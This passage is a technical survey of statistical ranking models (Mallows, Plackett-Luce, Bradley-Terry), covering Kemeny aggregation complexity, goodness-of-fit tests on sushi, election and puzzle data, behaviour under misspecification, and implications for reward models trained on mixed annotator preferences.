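Under any rule, the number of votes needed grows at least logarithmically with m. For any centre, m − 1 other rankings differ from it by swapping two neighbours. Each such swap changes the distance to any vote by one, so it changes the probability of n votes by a factor of at most 1/φⁿ. If n is too small compared with log m, no rule can reliably distinguish the centre from all these rankings. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the Kemeny rule, with ties broken at random, needs the fewest votes of any rule. Kemeny is the maximum likelihood rule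 here, but that alone doesn't guarantee the result, because they also construct a different model of voters' errors in which the maximum likelihood rule is not the best.

Plurality, which ranks candidates by their number of first places, does far worse than pairwise majorities. It has to order the candidates at the bottom of the central ranking, who almost never come first. With 20 candidates and φ = 1/2, the last candidate comes first about once in a million votes, and the one above it about twice in a million. For a 75% chance of returning the correct ranking, plurality needs at least 65,000 votes with 20 candidates and 67 million with 30, while pairwise majorities need at most 113 votes with 20 candidates and 127 with 30.

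Plurality finds the true central ranking given enough votes, because candidates higher in that ranking are more likely to come first. Rules that award different points for every place, such as the Borda count, use each voter's whole ranking. These rules need at most on the order of m² log(m/ε) votes if the point gaps between successive places are similar.

### When the centre is hard to compute

Even with enough votes, computing the Kemeny ranking can be difficult. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard in general. With two votes it is easy, because each vote is a Kemeny ranking. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues raised the case of three votes in 2001, and it remained open until July 2026. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*,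 then independently proved that the problem is NP-hard even with three votes. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction that Peters uses.

Peters shows that a fast method for finding Kemeny rankings would also give a fast way to solve a known hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The proof represents each point by six blocks of candidates that have two equally good orders, one for each group. It represents each link by two more candidates, which add less to the total distance if the link's endpoints are in different groups. A ranking with the smallest total distance therefore gives a division with the most links between the groups.

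The difficulty comes from cycles of majorities, because every ranking has to go against at least one majority in each cycle. With many overlapping cycles, there may be a huge number of combinations of majorities to compare. Without cycles or ties, sorting the candidates by majority gives the Kemeny ranking.

Madarasi shows that if every majority is larger than two thirds, the majorities contain no cycles and form a complete order. In a cycle of three candidates, each voter can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so at least one majority has the support of at most two thirds of voters. When the majorities form a complete order, that order is the most likely centre of a Mallows model with a given φ. Finding the centre is already NP-hard when every pair splits exactly two to one.

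This problem does not arise when the votes really come from a Mallows model and there are enough of them. If φ is below 1/2, neighbouring candidates appear in their central order in more than two thirds of votes on average, and other pairs do so more often. If φ is above 1/2, some majorities will be smaller than two thirds, but with enough votes they will still match the central order and so form no cycles. On the order of log m votes are therefore enough to identify the centre and to find it by sorting.

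With fewer votes, the majorities may still form cycles, but *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) shows that we can usually compute the Kemeny ranking efficiently. The algorithm starts by sorting the candidates by average position. With high probability, both this ordering and the Kemeny ranking put every candidate within order log m places of its true position, so the search can ignore any ranking that moves a candidate far from its starting place. The running time is a power of m whose exponent approaches 1 as the number of votes grows, whereas checking every ranking would take time proportional to at least m!.

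This algorithm finds the best ranking for the observed votes, which may not be the true centre. With a fixed number of votes, the total error in the candidates' positions grows in proportion to the number of candidates, m. Faster computers can't remove that error, because the votes don't contain enough information.

Meilă and colleagues instead use an algorithm that always finds the exact Kemeny ranking if it has enough time. It builds rankings from the top and drops a partial ranking once no completion of it could be the best. At best, it creates only 54 partial rankings for ten candidates, but in the worst case it takes time of order m! for m candidates. The search is fast when voters agree strongly, but it can be impractical when votes are nearly random or come from a mixture of groups with different centres.

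### Learning the distance as well

All these fits assume that we know which distance the voters' errors follow. A wrong choice affects the estimated centre less than the estimated φ. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, given unlimited votes, pairwise-majority consistent rules find the true centre whenever a ranking's probability falls as its distance from the centre grows. The distance can be Kendall tau, Spearman's footrule, or the largest number of places that any candidate moves, and the probability doesn't have to fall exponentially as it does in Mallows.

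In *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, Yeganeh Alimohammadi and Kiana Asgari estimate the distance, the centre and the dispersion from the votes. To compute the distance, they raise the number of places each candidate has moved from the centre to a power t, then add up the results. This gives the footrule when t = 1 and Spearman's rho when t = 2. A larger t makes long moves less probable relative to short ones.

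They find the centre first, using t = 1 even though the true exponent is unknown. This still recovers the true centre as votes accumulate, because any other ranking has at least two candidates in the wrong order, and correcting them lowers the expected distance for every positive exponent. Using t = 1 also makes the computation easy. The amount a candidate adds to the total distance depends only on its own place, so the task is to match candidates to places with the smallest total distance, which fast algorithms can do.

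For n votes on m candidates, they give an upper bound on the probability of a wrong centre:

m! × exp(−n/(3m⁴)).

For ten candidates, the bound falls below 5% only after about 543,000 votes, so it is of little use for datasets of ordinary size. It also doesn't depend on the dispersion, so it can hold only when the votes are concentrated enough around the centre. For example, with two candidates and 480 votes, the bound is below one in 10,000, but if the two orders have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the majority will be wrong nearly half of the time.

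With the centre fixed, Alimohammadi and Asgari estimate the exponent and the dispersion by matching two averages, the average distance of the votes from the centre and the rate at which that average changes with the exponent. They prove that the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n and approach a normal distribution. In simulations with 15 candidates, the method recovered the true values accurately.

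They then fitted the model to media rankings of ten American college teams in each of two sports, and to the sushi survey. The uncertainties are standard deviations over repeated random samples of the data:

| Data | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|
| Football, 10 teams | 0.44 ± 0.06 |
| Basketball, 10 teams | 1.10 ± 0.06 |
| Sushi, 10 kinds | 0.76 ± 0.38 |
| Football, 100 teams | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| Basketball, 100 teams | 0.002 ± 0.002 |

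With the basketball exponent for ten teams, moving a team nine places adds about 11 times as much distance as moving it one place. With the football exponent, it adds only 2.6 times as much. Alimohammadi and Asgari connect this difference to upsets, in which a low-ranked team beats a top team. But the data are weekly rankings by media outlets and analysts, so the exponents directly describe how far these rankings differ.

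With 100 teams, both exponents fall almost to zero, which makes it hard to treat the exponent as a property of each sport. Near zero, a move of any length adds nearly the same distance, and the model approaches one based on the Hamming distance. To make these fits feasible, the algorithm ignores rankings in which any team moves more than seven places. The guarantee for this kind of approximation covers only exponents of at least 1, so it may have affected the estimates.

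The learned distance improved predictions for new rankings. With ten basketball teams, it ordered 59.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 56.4% for the Kendall tau model and 49.5% for Plackett-Luce. On the sushi data, the figures were 51.6%, 51.1% and 48.2%. Alimohammadi and Asgari suggest that Plackett-Luce may have overfitted the basketball data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the sushi result, because the model had only nine free weights and 4,000 rankings to learn from. Majorities in the sushi survey agree on a complete order, so a properly fitted Plackett-Luce model should do better than chance. Comparing the two Mallows models is therefore more informative than comparing them with Plackett-Luce.

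## Do real people's rankings follow either model?

Large collections of people's rankings usually depart from both models by more than chance can explain. In some of these collections, Plackett-Luce still predicts new votes better than guessing, and fitting either model can produce a sensible overall order even when the model describes the data badly.

### Testing the fit

The most direct test compares the number of votes for each ranking with the number the fitted model predicts. For each ranking, we square the difference and divide by the predicted number, then add up the results. If the model is right and predicts at least about five votes for every ranking, this total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, so we can check whether it is too large to be due to chance.

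Comparing the predicted and observed number of votes for each possible order is practical for the American Psychological Association election that Choulakian and Allard analyse, in which voters ranked five candidates. It does not work for the sushi survey, where nearly all the possible orders have no votes. For data like this, researchers compare summaries, such as the share of people who prefer one item to the other in each of the 45 pairs, or measure how well the model predicts votes that were not used to fit it.

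A wrong model can pass such a test if there are too few votes. Suppose votes on three candidates really come from a Mallows model with φ = 1/2, and we test whether they follow Plackett-Luce. The closest Plackett-Luce distribution has weights of about 3.4, 1.8 and 1, and the divergence from the true distribution to it is only about 0.011. With 100 votes, a test that rejects a correct model 5% of the time would reject Plackett-Luce about 20% of the time. It takes about 500 votes to raise this to 80%.

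With many votes, the test rejects even models that are nearly right. Given 44,000 votes on three candidates, it would usually detect a divergence of 0.00012, which is too small to matter for most purposes. We therefore need to know the size of the misfit as well as the test result.

Some tests assume a Mallows model rather than check whether it fits the data. Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, in *Identity testing for Mallows model*, assume that the votes come from some Mallows model and test whether it is a specified one. They start with the case where the central ranking is known and test whether the dispersion has a given value. Their first test is impractical even for medium-sized data, because it requires the exact distribution of the statistic that summarises the votes. Xia (2020), in *Optimal Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Social Choice*, also assumes a Mallows model, with known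 dispersion, and tests whether a particular candidate is the true winner.

*Private and Non-private Uniformity Testing for Ranking Data* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and Zampetakis, 2021) shows that a test that assumes a Mallows model can need only two votes to distinguish it from the uniform distribution, if there are enough candidates. For example, two uniformly random rankings of 100 candidates disagree on about 50% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. Two votes from a Mallows model with φ = 0.91 each reverse about 17% of the pairs in the central ranking on average, so they disagree with each other on at most about 34% on average. But rejecting the uniform distribution isn't evidence for Mallows, because with enough votes a test would also reject it for the town split between abc and cba, which no Mallows model describes well.

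### Luce's choice axiom across lists

Plackett-Luce also predicts that the odds between two candidates stay the same when others join or leave the list. We can test this by offering some people a pair and others the same pair with a third candidate. About 160 choices from each list give an 80% chance of detecting a change in the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, as in the bus example. For a change to only 1.1:1, the same chance requires about 8,600 choices from each. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that Luce roughly calculated in his book that an accurate comparison would take thousands of choices.

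Seshadri and Ugander prove that a general test is much harder, because the axiom can fail on any list. Any test that reliably catches the worst possible violations needs a number of choices at least proportional to √d, where d is the total number of places on all the lists under study (a pair adds two, a list of five adds five). Going from 10 candidates to 20 multiplies this minimum by about 45 if the study covers every possible list, and roughly doubles it if the study covers only pairs.

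Economists have used several tests of the axiom since 1977. Most compare the weights estimated with and without one of the candidates. Seshadri and Ugander review simulations in which these tests often rejected the axiom when the data satisfied it, even in extremely large samples, and often failed to reject it when the data violated it. Many published results from these tests are therefore weak evidence in either direction.

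The axiom did fail in a comparison across lists of different sizes. *When majority voting fails* (2012) analyses five tasks in which people picked the best answer from two, three or four options. Bradley-Terry weights fitted the choices for each number of options, but no single set of weights fitted all three, so the choices between four options alone would not have revealed the failure. The weights could differ if people choose less carefully when there are more options, since that would bring the odds closer to even without changing anyone's opinion of the answers.

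*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) provides a test of whether any set of weights could have produced a given set of pairwise comparisons. Passing the test would not show that complete rankings follow Plackett-Luce, because rankings that people build by repeated elimination can also pass.

### What the sushi rankings look like

The sushi survey's 5,000 rankings are enough to test each model's predictions about pairs. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao and colleagues fit both models to these rankings by maximum likelihood, then compared the predicted and actual shares of rankings that put one kind of sushi above another. They also fit a model that sorts noisy scores, like Thurstone's, but lets the amount of normal noise differ between kinds of sushi. Its predictions closely matched the actual shares, while those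 of Plackett-Luce and Mallows had clear errors.

Mallows fails because it requires people to agree equally often on the order of every pair of neighbours in the central ranking. In the model with normal noise, people put fatty tuna ahead of tuna 69% of the time, but tuna ahead of shrimp, the next in order, only 55% of the time. With 5,000 votes, the sampling error of each share is less than one percentage point, so chance can't explain a gap of 14 points. People also agreed strongly that cucumber roll belonged last, but were split almost evenly on many neighbouring pairs in the middle.

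Plackett-Luce can handle uneven gaps but not controversial foods, whose scores vary widely. In the survey, sea urchin had the most variable score and tuna roll the least. Suppose a steady food and a controversial food both have an average score of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the steady food and 3 for the controversial one. A favourite with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 beats the steady food 76% of the time and the controversial food 62% of the time. A disliked food with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 loses to them 76% and 62% of the time. The controversial food therefore does better than the steady one against the favourite but worse against the disliked food. Plackett-Luce gives each food a single weight, so the controversial food would need a larger weight than the steady one to fit the first result and a smaller weight to fit the second.

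Mao and colleagues don't test their model on new votes, but overfitting is unlikely to explain its success, because they fix two of its 20 parameters in advance and estimate the other 18 from 5,000 rankings. However, matching the pairs doesn't show that the model gets the complete rankings right.

A food may also be controversial because the population contains groups with different tastes. Lu and Boutilier fit mixtures of Mallows models to real preference data. Each group in a mixture has its own share of the population, central ranking and dispersion, so one group can put sea urchin near the top and another near the bottom. Even if every group follows a Mallows model, the whole population generally doesn't. A good fit from a mixture is therefore a reason to doubt a single Mallows model, but it doesn't prove that the groups exist, because adding groups makes a model more flexible whatever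 causes the variation.

### Predicting votes that the model hasn't seen

In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Arjun Seshadri, Stephen Ragain and Johan Ugander compare models by how well they predict new votes. They split each dataset into five parts, fit the models to four and calculate the log-probability of the votes in the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every part.

Their own model also builds rankings from the top down, but a candidate's chances depend on which others remain. It has a parameter u(x,z) for the effect of z's presence on x, and the probability of choosing x from a pool is proportional to

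exp(Σ u(x,z)),

where the sum runs over the other candidates z in the pool. If u(x,z) is always minus z's score, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce. The version they test on real data describes each candidate with two short lists of numbers, and computes u(x,z) from one of x's lists and one of z's. With eight numbers in each list, the results for people's votes are as follows. Losses are average negative log-probabilities, so lower is better, and the last column shows how many times more probable the new model makes a typical new vote.

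| Data | Rankings | Plackett-Luce loss | Context-dependent loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 14.24 | 13.47 | 2.2 |
| Dublin North, 2002 | 43,942 | 8.36 | 7.59 | 2.2 |
| Dublin West, 2002 | 29,988 | 6.36 | 5.86 | 1.6 |
| Meath, 2002 | 64,081 | 8.46 | 7.56 | 2.5 |
| Ten smaller datasets | 5,116 | 5.52 | 5.54 | 1.0 |

Uniform guessing, which gives all ten kinds of sushi an equal chance in every position, would have a loss of log(10!), or 15.10. Plackett-Luce therefore makes a typical sushi ranking 2.4 times as probable as uniform guessing does, and the context-dependent model makes it 5.1 times as probable. This suggests that Plackett-Luce captures some of the structure in these preferences but misses a large part of it. The context-dependent model's extra flexibility did not help on the ten smaller datasets. It did better than Plackett-Luce on car races, where the loss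 fell from 113.0 to 102.6, and on search-engine rankings, where it fell from 12.2 to 9.8, but neither dataset records people's preferences.

In the three Irish elections, voters could rank as many candidates as they liked. Plackett-Luce and the context-dependent model predicted first choices about equally well, but the context-dependent model's advantage was largest for the choices just below the top. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Plackett-Luce cannot capture this pattern because it assumes that a voter's first choice affects the second only by removing one candidate from the pool. Under the model, a supporter of one party is therefore as likely as anyone else to choose a given remaining candidate next.

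The comparison reports a loss of 22.23 for Mallows on the sushi data, far worse than the loss of about 15.10 from uniform guessing. This can't be a fair measure of the model, because setting φ to 1 makes every ranking equally likely, whatever the centre, so Mallows with a well-chosen φ should do at least about as well as uniform guessing. The researchers chose the centre with a fast approximate method and then optimised the dispersion numerically, and they say only that Mallows performs poorly when fitted this way. The result suggests a problem with the fitting procedure and doesn't reliably show whether Mallows or Plackett-Luce is the better model.

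Sometimes a complete order may not exist. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* analyses lists of bishops who witnessed legal documents in the twelfth century, where people of higher status came earlier. A hierarchy that leaves some pairs of bishops unordered explained the lists better than well-known models that rank everyone. These lists record status, not preferences, but people ranking candidates may likewise have no settled opinion about some pairs and still write them down in some order.

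### Votes with a known correct order

When the candidates have a correct order, we can also check whether people's errors scatter around it as the models assume. Liu, Crispino and colleagues (2019), in *Model-based learning from preference data*, asked 12 people to rank 20 potatoes by weight, without using scales or talking to each other, and then weighed the potatoes. They used Bayesian methods to fit a Plackett-Luce model and Mallows models with three distances.

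All four models recovered an order close to the true one. For Plackett-Luce, the mean squared error was 1.45, so a potato was typically about 1.2 places from its true position. The estimated ranks were least certain for three potatoes in the middle, whose weights differed by only a few grams. Most people overestimated one potato, labelled Q, and the Mallows models based on Kendall tau and the footrule gave high probability to ranks that were too high for it. Asking more people would probably not have fixed this, since the models assume that errors cancel out and most people made the same error. Liu and colleagues say that they meant to illustrate the methods, not to compare their precision. Twelve votes are also far too few to test either model's distribution over the 20! possible rankings.

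*Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2013) reports a much larger experiment that is better suited to testing the models. Online workers were paid 10 cents to put four items in order. In one task, they sorted sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. In the other, they sorted pictures with about 200 dots each from fewest dots to most. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 sets of items per level and about 20 rankings of each set, or about 3,200 rankings per task. About 1,300 people took part, and nobody ranked the same set twice.

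The researchers first simulated votes from a Mallows model and from Thurstone's model, with ten voters and four candidates. In both simulations, plurality was consistently the worst rule for finding the best candidate, and the Borda count was among the best. The researchers then applied the same rules to random groups of ten human votes. With these votes, Borda was among the rules that most often misidentified the best item, and several of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. Plurality was never the worst at this task, but it did badly at recovering the complete order, as it had in the simulations.

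One possible reason is that people identify the first item more reliably than the models assume. Mao and colleagues later fitted their model with normal noise to the same data and found that, at every level of difficulty, workers compared puzzles close to the solution more accurately than puzzles far from it. First places then contain better information than lower places, which favours plurality. A Mallows model with a single φ can't represent this, but the generalised version could. Workers also differed in effort. Most judged the puzzles by eye, while a few wrote programs to solve them, so a single φ is unlikely to describe them all. Differences in effort explain the dots results less well, because workers reported no such differences in method there and the voting rules still performed differently from the simulations.

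### Using a model that the data reject

The fitted parameters of both models can be useful summaries of votes that follow neither model, just as an average is useful even when the data don't follow a bell curve. Whatever process produced the votes, the fitted Plackett-Luce weights, if finite, reproduce the number of draws each candidate won, and the fitted Mallows model gives the ranking closest to the votes and their average distance from it.

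*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, uses Plackett-Luce in this way. Participants ranked several AI models, and the analysis gives each model one weight and calculates its chance of beating each of the others. The study also analyses first choices separately. If Plackett-Luce were correct, first choices and complete rankings would give the same weights apart from sampling error, so a large difference would suggest that the weights leave out something about how participants ranked the models.

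A simple model can also predict better than a more flexible one when there are few rankings to learn from. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) tests this with simulated rankings of four items that depend on five features of each person. In one simulation, the rankings followed Plackett-Luce for each kind of person, but the scores depended on the features in a way that the fitted Plackett-Luce model could not reproduce. With 500 rankings, the fitted model still beat a more flexible method. The two were close with 2,000, and the flexible method was ahead on all four measures with 10,000.

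The defence works for comparing the average standing of candidates and for finding a consensus order when majorities agree on one, but not for questions about which candidates the same voters tend to favour. If a candidate in Meath withdraws, Plackett-Luce predicts that their first-choice votes will go to the other candidates in proportion to those candidates' weights, although many of those supporters would probably turn to someone from the same party. The defence also fails when researchers use simulated votes to choose a voting rule, as the experiment with puzzles and dots showed, and when they need to know how confident to be, as with potato Q.

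## What does a fitted model converge to when the votes follow neither?

Even when the votes follow neither Plackett-Luce nor Mallows, a model fitted by maximum likelihood approaches the member of its own family with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. More votes reduce the sampling error but not this divergence, which depends only on the family and the voters.

### The closest member of the family

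The reasoning is almost the same as for votes that follow the model. The log-likelihood per vote approaches a quantity that depends only on the voters, minus the divergence, so the best-fitting parameters approach the ones with the smallest divergence, even if it is not zero. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits the general result, which holds under some regularity conditions, to work by Huber in 1967 and White in 1982.

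*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) calls the limit the "least false" parameter and gives the example of an exponential distribution fitted to waiting times that are not exponential. As we measure more waits, the fitted rate approaches one divided by the true average wait, so the fitted distribution ends up with the right average but the wrong shape. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that the limit can mislead an analyst who wants a different quantity.

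The fitted model converges only if one member of the family is closer to the true distribution of votes than all the others. Plackett-Luce models never tie for closest, because the expected log-likelihood is concave in the scores, but Mallows models can. Suppose a third of voters hold the ranking abc, a third bca and a third cab. Mallows models centred on any of these three rankings, with φ ≈ 0.83, are equally close to the true distribution. Small chance differences between the sizes of the three groups decide which centre fits best, so the fitted centre keeps switching as votes accumulate. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to the same votes approaches three equal weights.

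### Plackett-Luce fitted to Mallows votes

Suppose the votes come from a Mallows model with central ranking abc and φ = 1/2, and we fit Plackett-Luce to an unlimited number of them. The fitted weights must reproduce the share of votes in which each candidate wins a draw, which happens whenever it isn't last. That share is 18/21 for a, 15/21 for b and 9/21 for c. Write A, B and C for the weights and let them add up to one. Since b comes first in 6/21 of votes and c in 3/21, the condition for a is

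A + (6/21) × A/(A + C) + (3/21) × A/(A + B) = 18/21.

Together with the matching conditions for b and c, this gives weights of about 0.544, 0.295 and 0.161. As a check, the three terms for a are 0.544, 0.220 and 0.093, which add up to 0.857, or 18/21.

| Ranking | True Mallows share | Closest Plackett-Luce | Weights 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 38.1% | 35.2% | 38.1% |
| acb | 19.0% | 19.2% | 19.0% |
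| bac | 19.0% | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| bca | 9.5% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| cab | 9.5% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| cba | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.8% |

The fitted model orders the candidates correctly, but it puts about 5.7% of the probability on the wrong rankings. Most of the excess is on bac, while abc and bca get too little.

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would misplace only 3.8%. Maximum likelihood does not select them because their divergence is higher, at 0.014 compared with 0.011. Divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so it heavily penalises a model that gives a ranking much less probability than it should, as these weights do for bca. The member of a family that maximum likelihood selects is therefore the closest in divergence, but not necessarily by other measures.

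With n votes, sampling error adds about 1/n to the average divergence. For 100 votes that is about 0.01, close to the permanent gap of 0.011. For 10,000 votes it is about 0.0001, and nearly all of the divergence comes from using the wrong model.

### Two opposed camps

The gap is much larger if half of the voters hold abc and half hold cba. By symmetry, a and c get equal weights, which we can set to 1. Write w for b's weight. In every vote b loses the first draw and wins the second, so the model must expect it to win one draw per vote:

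w/(w + 2) + w/(w + 1) = 1.

This simplifies to w² = 2, so b's weight is √2. The fitted model puts b first with probability √2/(2 + √2), or 41%, although nobody ranks it first. Its most probable rankings are bac and bca, at 20.7% each, while the voters' two rankings get 17.2% each. The divergence is 1.07, only slightly lower than the 1.10 for a model that gives all six rankings equal probability.

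Now suppose we ask each voter to compare one randomly chosen pair instead. Every pair splits 50 to 50, so a Bradley-Terry fit approaches three equal weights, which differs from the limit for the same voters' complete rankings. If the votes followed Plackett-Luce, fitting complete rankings and fitting pairs would recover the same weights, as Han and Xu proved. Under misspecification, the closest model depends on the kind of data. Even with the Mallows votes above, complete rankings give weights of about 3.37 : 1.83 : 1 and equally sampled pairs give about 3.49 : 1.87 : 1.

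A Mallows fit to the two equal camps also approaches the uniform distribution. Every possible centre differs from the votes by 1.5 reversed pairs on average, which is exactly the average expected when φ = 1.

If the camps are unequal, the fitted order can depend on whether the data are complete rankings or pairs. When 60% hold abc and 40% hold cba, the Plackett-Luce weights for complete rankings are exactly 2 : 2 : 1, so a and b tie although 60% of voters prefer a. When the split is 55 to 45, b's weight is about 1.2 times a's, because b never comes last and this outweighs a's majority in the fit. A Bradley-Terry fit to equally sampled pairs puts a first in both cases. The closest model can therefore have the wrong order as well as the wrong probabilities. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a related result for restricted families of scoring functions such as neural networks,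 where a nearly optimal training loss doesn't guarantee few ranking errors.

The usual formula for standard errors also assumes that the model is right. When we fit complete rankings from two equal camps, the formula gives a standard error for the difference between a's and c's scores that is about 36% too small.

### Why equally sampled pairs give the Borda order

When every pair of candidates is equally likely to come up, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks the candidates by Borda count. A candidate's Borda count here is the share of voters who prefer that candidate to another, averaged over all the other candidates.

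To prove this, write p(x,y) for the share of voters who prefer x to y, s_x for x's fitted score, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The fitted probability that x beats y is then σ(s_x − s_y). At the maximum of the likelihood, every candidate's predicted wins match its actual wins:

Σ σ(s_x − s_y) = Σ p(x,y),

where both sums run over the other candidates y. The right-hand side is x's Borda count, apart from a constant factor.

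If a has a higher fitted score than b, then under the model a is more likely than b to beat each third candidate, and a beats b with probability greater than one half. The left-hand side is therefore larger for a than for b, so a's Borda count must be larger too. By the same reasoning, candidates with equal scores have equal Borda counts, so the fitted scores and the Borda counts give the same order.

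A ridge penalty adds a multiple of s_x to the left-hand side. This term is also larger for the candidate with the higher score, so the proof still works. The proof assumes nothing about how people vote, but it does require that the pairs be sampled equally.

### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the Borda result to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. For example, if many annotators compare chatbot answers and the model isn't given their identities, those identities are hidden context. Fitting one set of scores to the comparisons then amounts to holding a Borda vote among the annotators.

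In one of their examples, 60% of people rank the options abc, 30% bca and 10% cba. Option a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 90 to 10. But the fitted Bradley-Terry weights for a, b and c are about 2.8 : 3.2 : 1, which puts b first because its large margin over c raises its Borda count. The model predicts that b beats a 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. The order also depends on how often the data collector samples each pair, since the fit would put a first if a and b were compared more than 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs.

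In the example, each person also has a utility for each option, a number for how much they value it. The average utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c, so the fit also gets the order of average utility wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values a at 0, while half of people prefer b and half prefer a. If b is worth 3 to the first half and −1 to the second, its average is 1, above a's. If b is worth 1 and −3, its average is −1, below a's. The comparisons split 50 to 50 in both cases. However, the fit does put the options in order of average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option.

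They also tested the effect of mixed criteria on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then measured how often each model agreed with the helpfulness judgements and how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots.

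| Reward model | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious model estimates a range of possible utilities for each answer and scores the answer by the bottom of that range. It penalises answers on which the two criteria disagree, without needing a record of which criterion each annotator used. These results show that mixing criteria matters in practice. They don't test the Borda theorem directly, because the dataset doesn't sample every pair from a fixed list of answers equally often.

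In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility this kind of fit can lose. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a constant β. A larger β makes choices less random. The population generally doesn't follow a Bradley-Terry model, even though each user does.

They describe a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from a and nothing from the other options, while everyone else gets a little from each of the others and nothing from a. The right group sizes make every pair split 50 to 50, so a single Bradley-Terry model gives all the options equal weights. Yet a's average utility is

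(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times that of any other option. If users choose an option worth 0 over an option worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and this factor is about 2.34. With one comparison per user, no voting rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss when there are many options. For the Borda rule, the worst case is larger than this factor but no larger than its square, about 5.5.

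These bounds assume that the two options in each pair are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the draw of one option can depend on the other, the worst-case loss from fitting one Bradley-Terry model to train a chatbot has no upper limit for a given β. When a single set of scores can't match all the pairs, the fit is less accurate on the rare ones. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked language models with one Bradley-Terry fit and compared new and highly ranked models more often than others. These worst-case results don't show how far any actual leaderboard is from the ranking by average utility.

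### Mixtures of several camps

*Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019) handles misspecification by treating the observed rankings as distorted versions of rankings that do follow Plackett-Luce. This can make the estimated order less sensitive to small distortions, but the result is still a single Plackett-Luce model, which can't represent two groups of voters with opposing preferences.

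A mixture of Plackett-Luce models can fit votes split evenly between abc and cba. It divides the population into k groups, each with its own Plackett-Luce weights, and averages their distributions, weighted by group size. With two equal groups, one with weights of 100, 10 and 1 for a, b and c and the other with the reverse, abc and cba each have a probability of 41%. More extreme weights bring both as close to 50% as we like, so the permanent gap between the model and the votes disappears.

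The groups themselves may be impossible to recover, because different mixtures can produce exactly the same votes. Consider two towns, each with two camps:

| Town | Share of voters | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both towns, abc and acb each have a probability of 26%, bac and cab 14.7%, and bca and cba 9.3%. In the first town a fifth of voters belong to a camp that likes a least, whereas in the second both camps like a best. No number of complete rankings can reveal which town the votes came from. A model that has this problem is non-identifiable, meaning that different parameters can give the same distribution. (Swapping the names of the groups doesn't count as a difference.)

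The example follows a construction in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proves that a mixture of k groups over m candidates is non-identifiable whenever m ≤ 2k − 1. A mixture of two groups is identifiable with four or more candidates. For more groups, the paper proves only that the mixture is identifiable for almost all parameter values, provided m is at least 6 and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten candidates, some parameter values are not identifiable when there are six or more groups, but almost all are identifiable up to at least 24 groups.

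These conditions cast doubt on some published interpretations. Gormley and Murphy fitted four groups to an Irish election dataset with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Identifying four groups in general would take at least eight candidates, and the weaker guarantee doesn't cover five candidates. Zhao and colleagues point out that a different set of blocs might therefore fit equally well. This would affect any claim about who the voters are, but not predictions of how often each ranking occurs, since those would be the same under either set of blocs.

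Shorter rankings make groups harder to identify. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that if each person sees and ranks only a few of the candidates, the number they rank replaces m in the condition m ≤ 2k − 1. Single pairwise comparisons therefore can't identify even two groups, however many candidates there are. If people instead list their favourites from all the candidates, the length of the list plus one replaces m. Two groups can be identified if people rank any four candidates, or give their top three from at least four.

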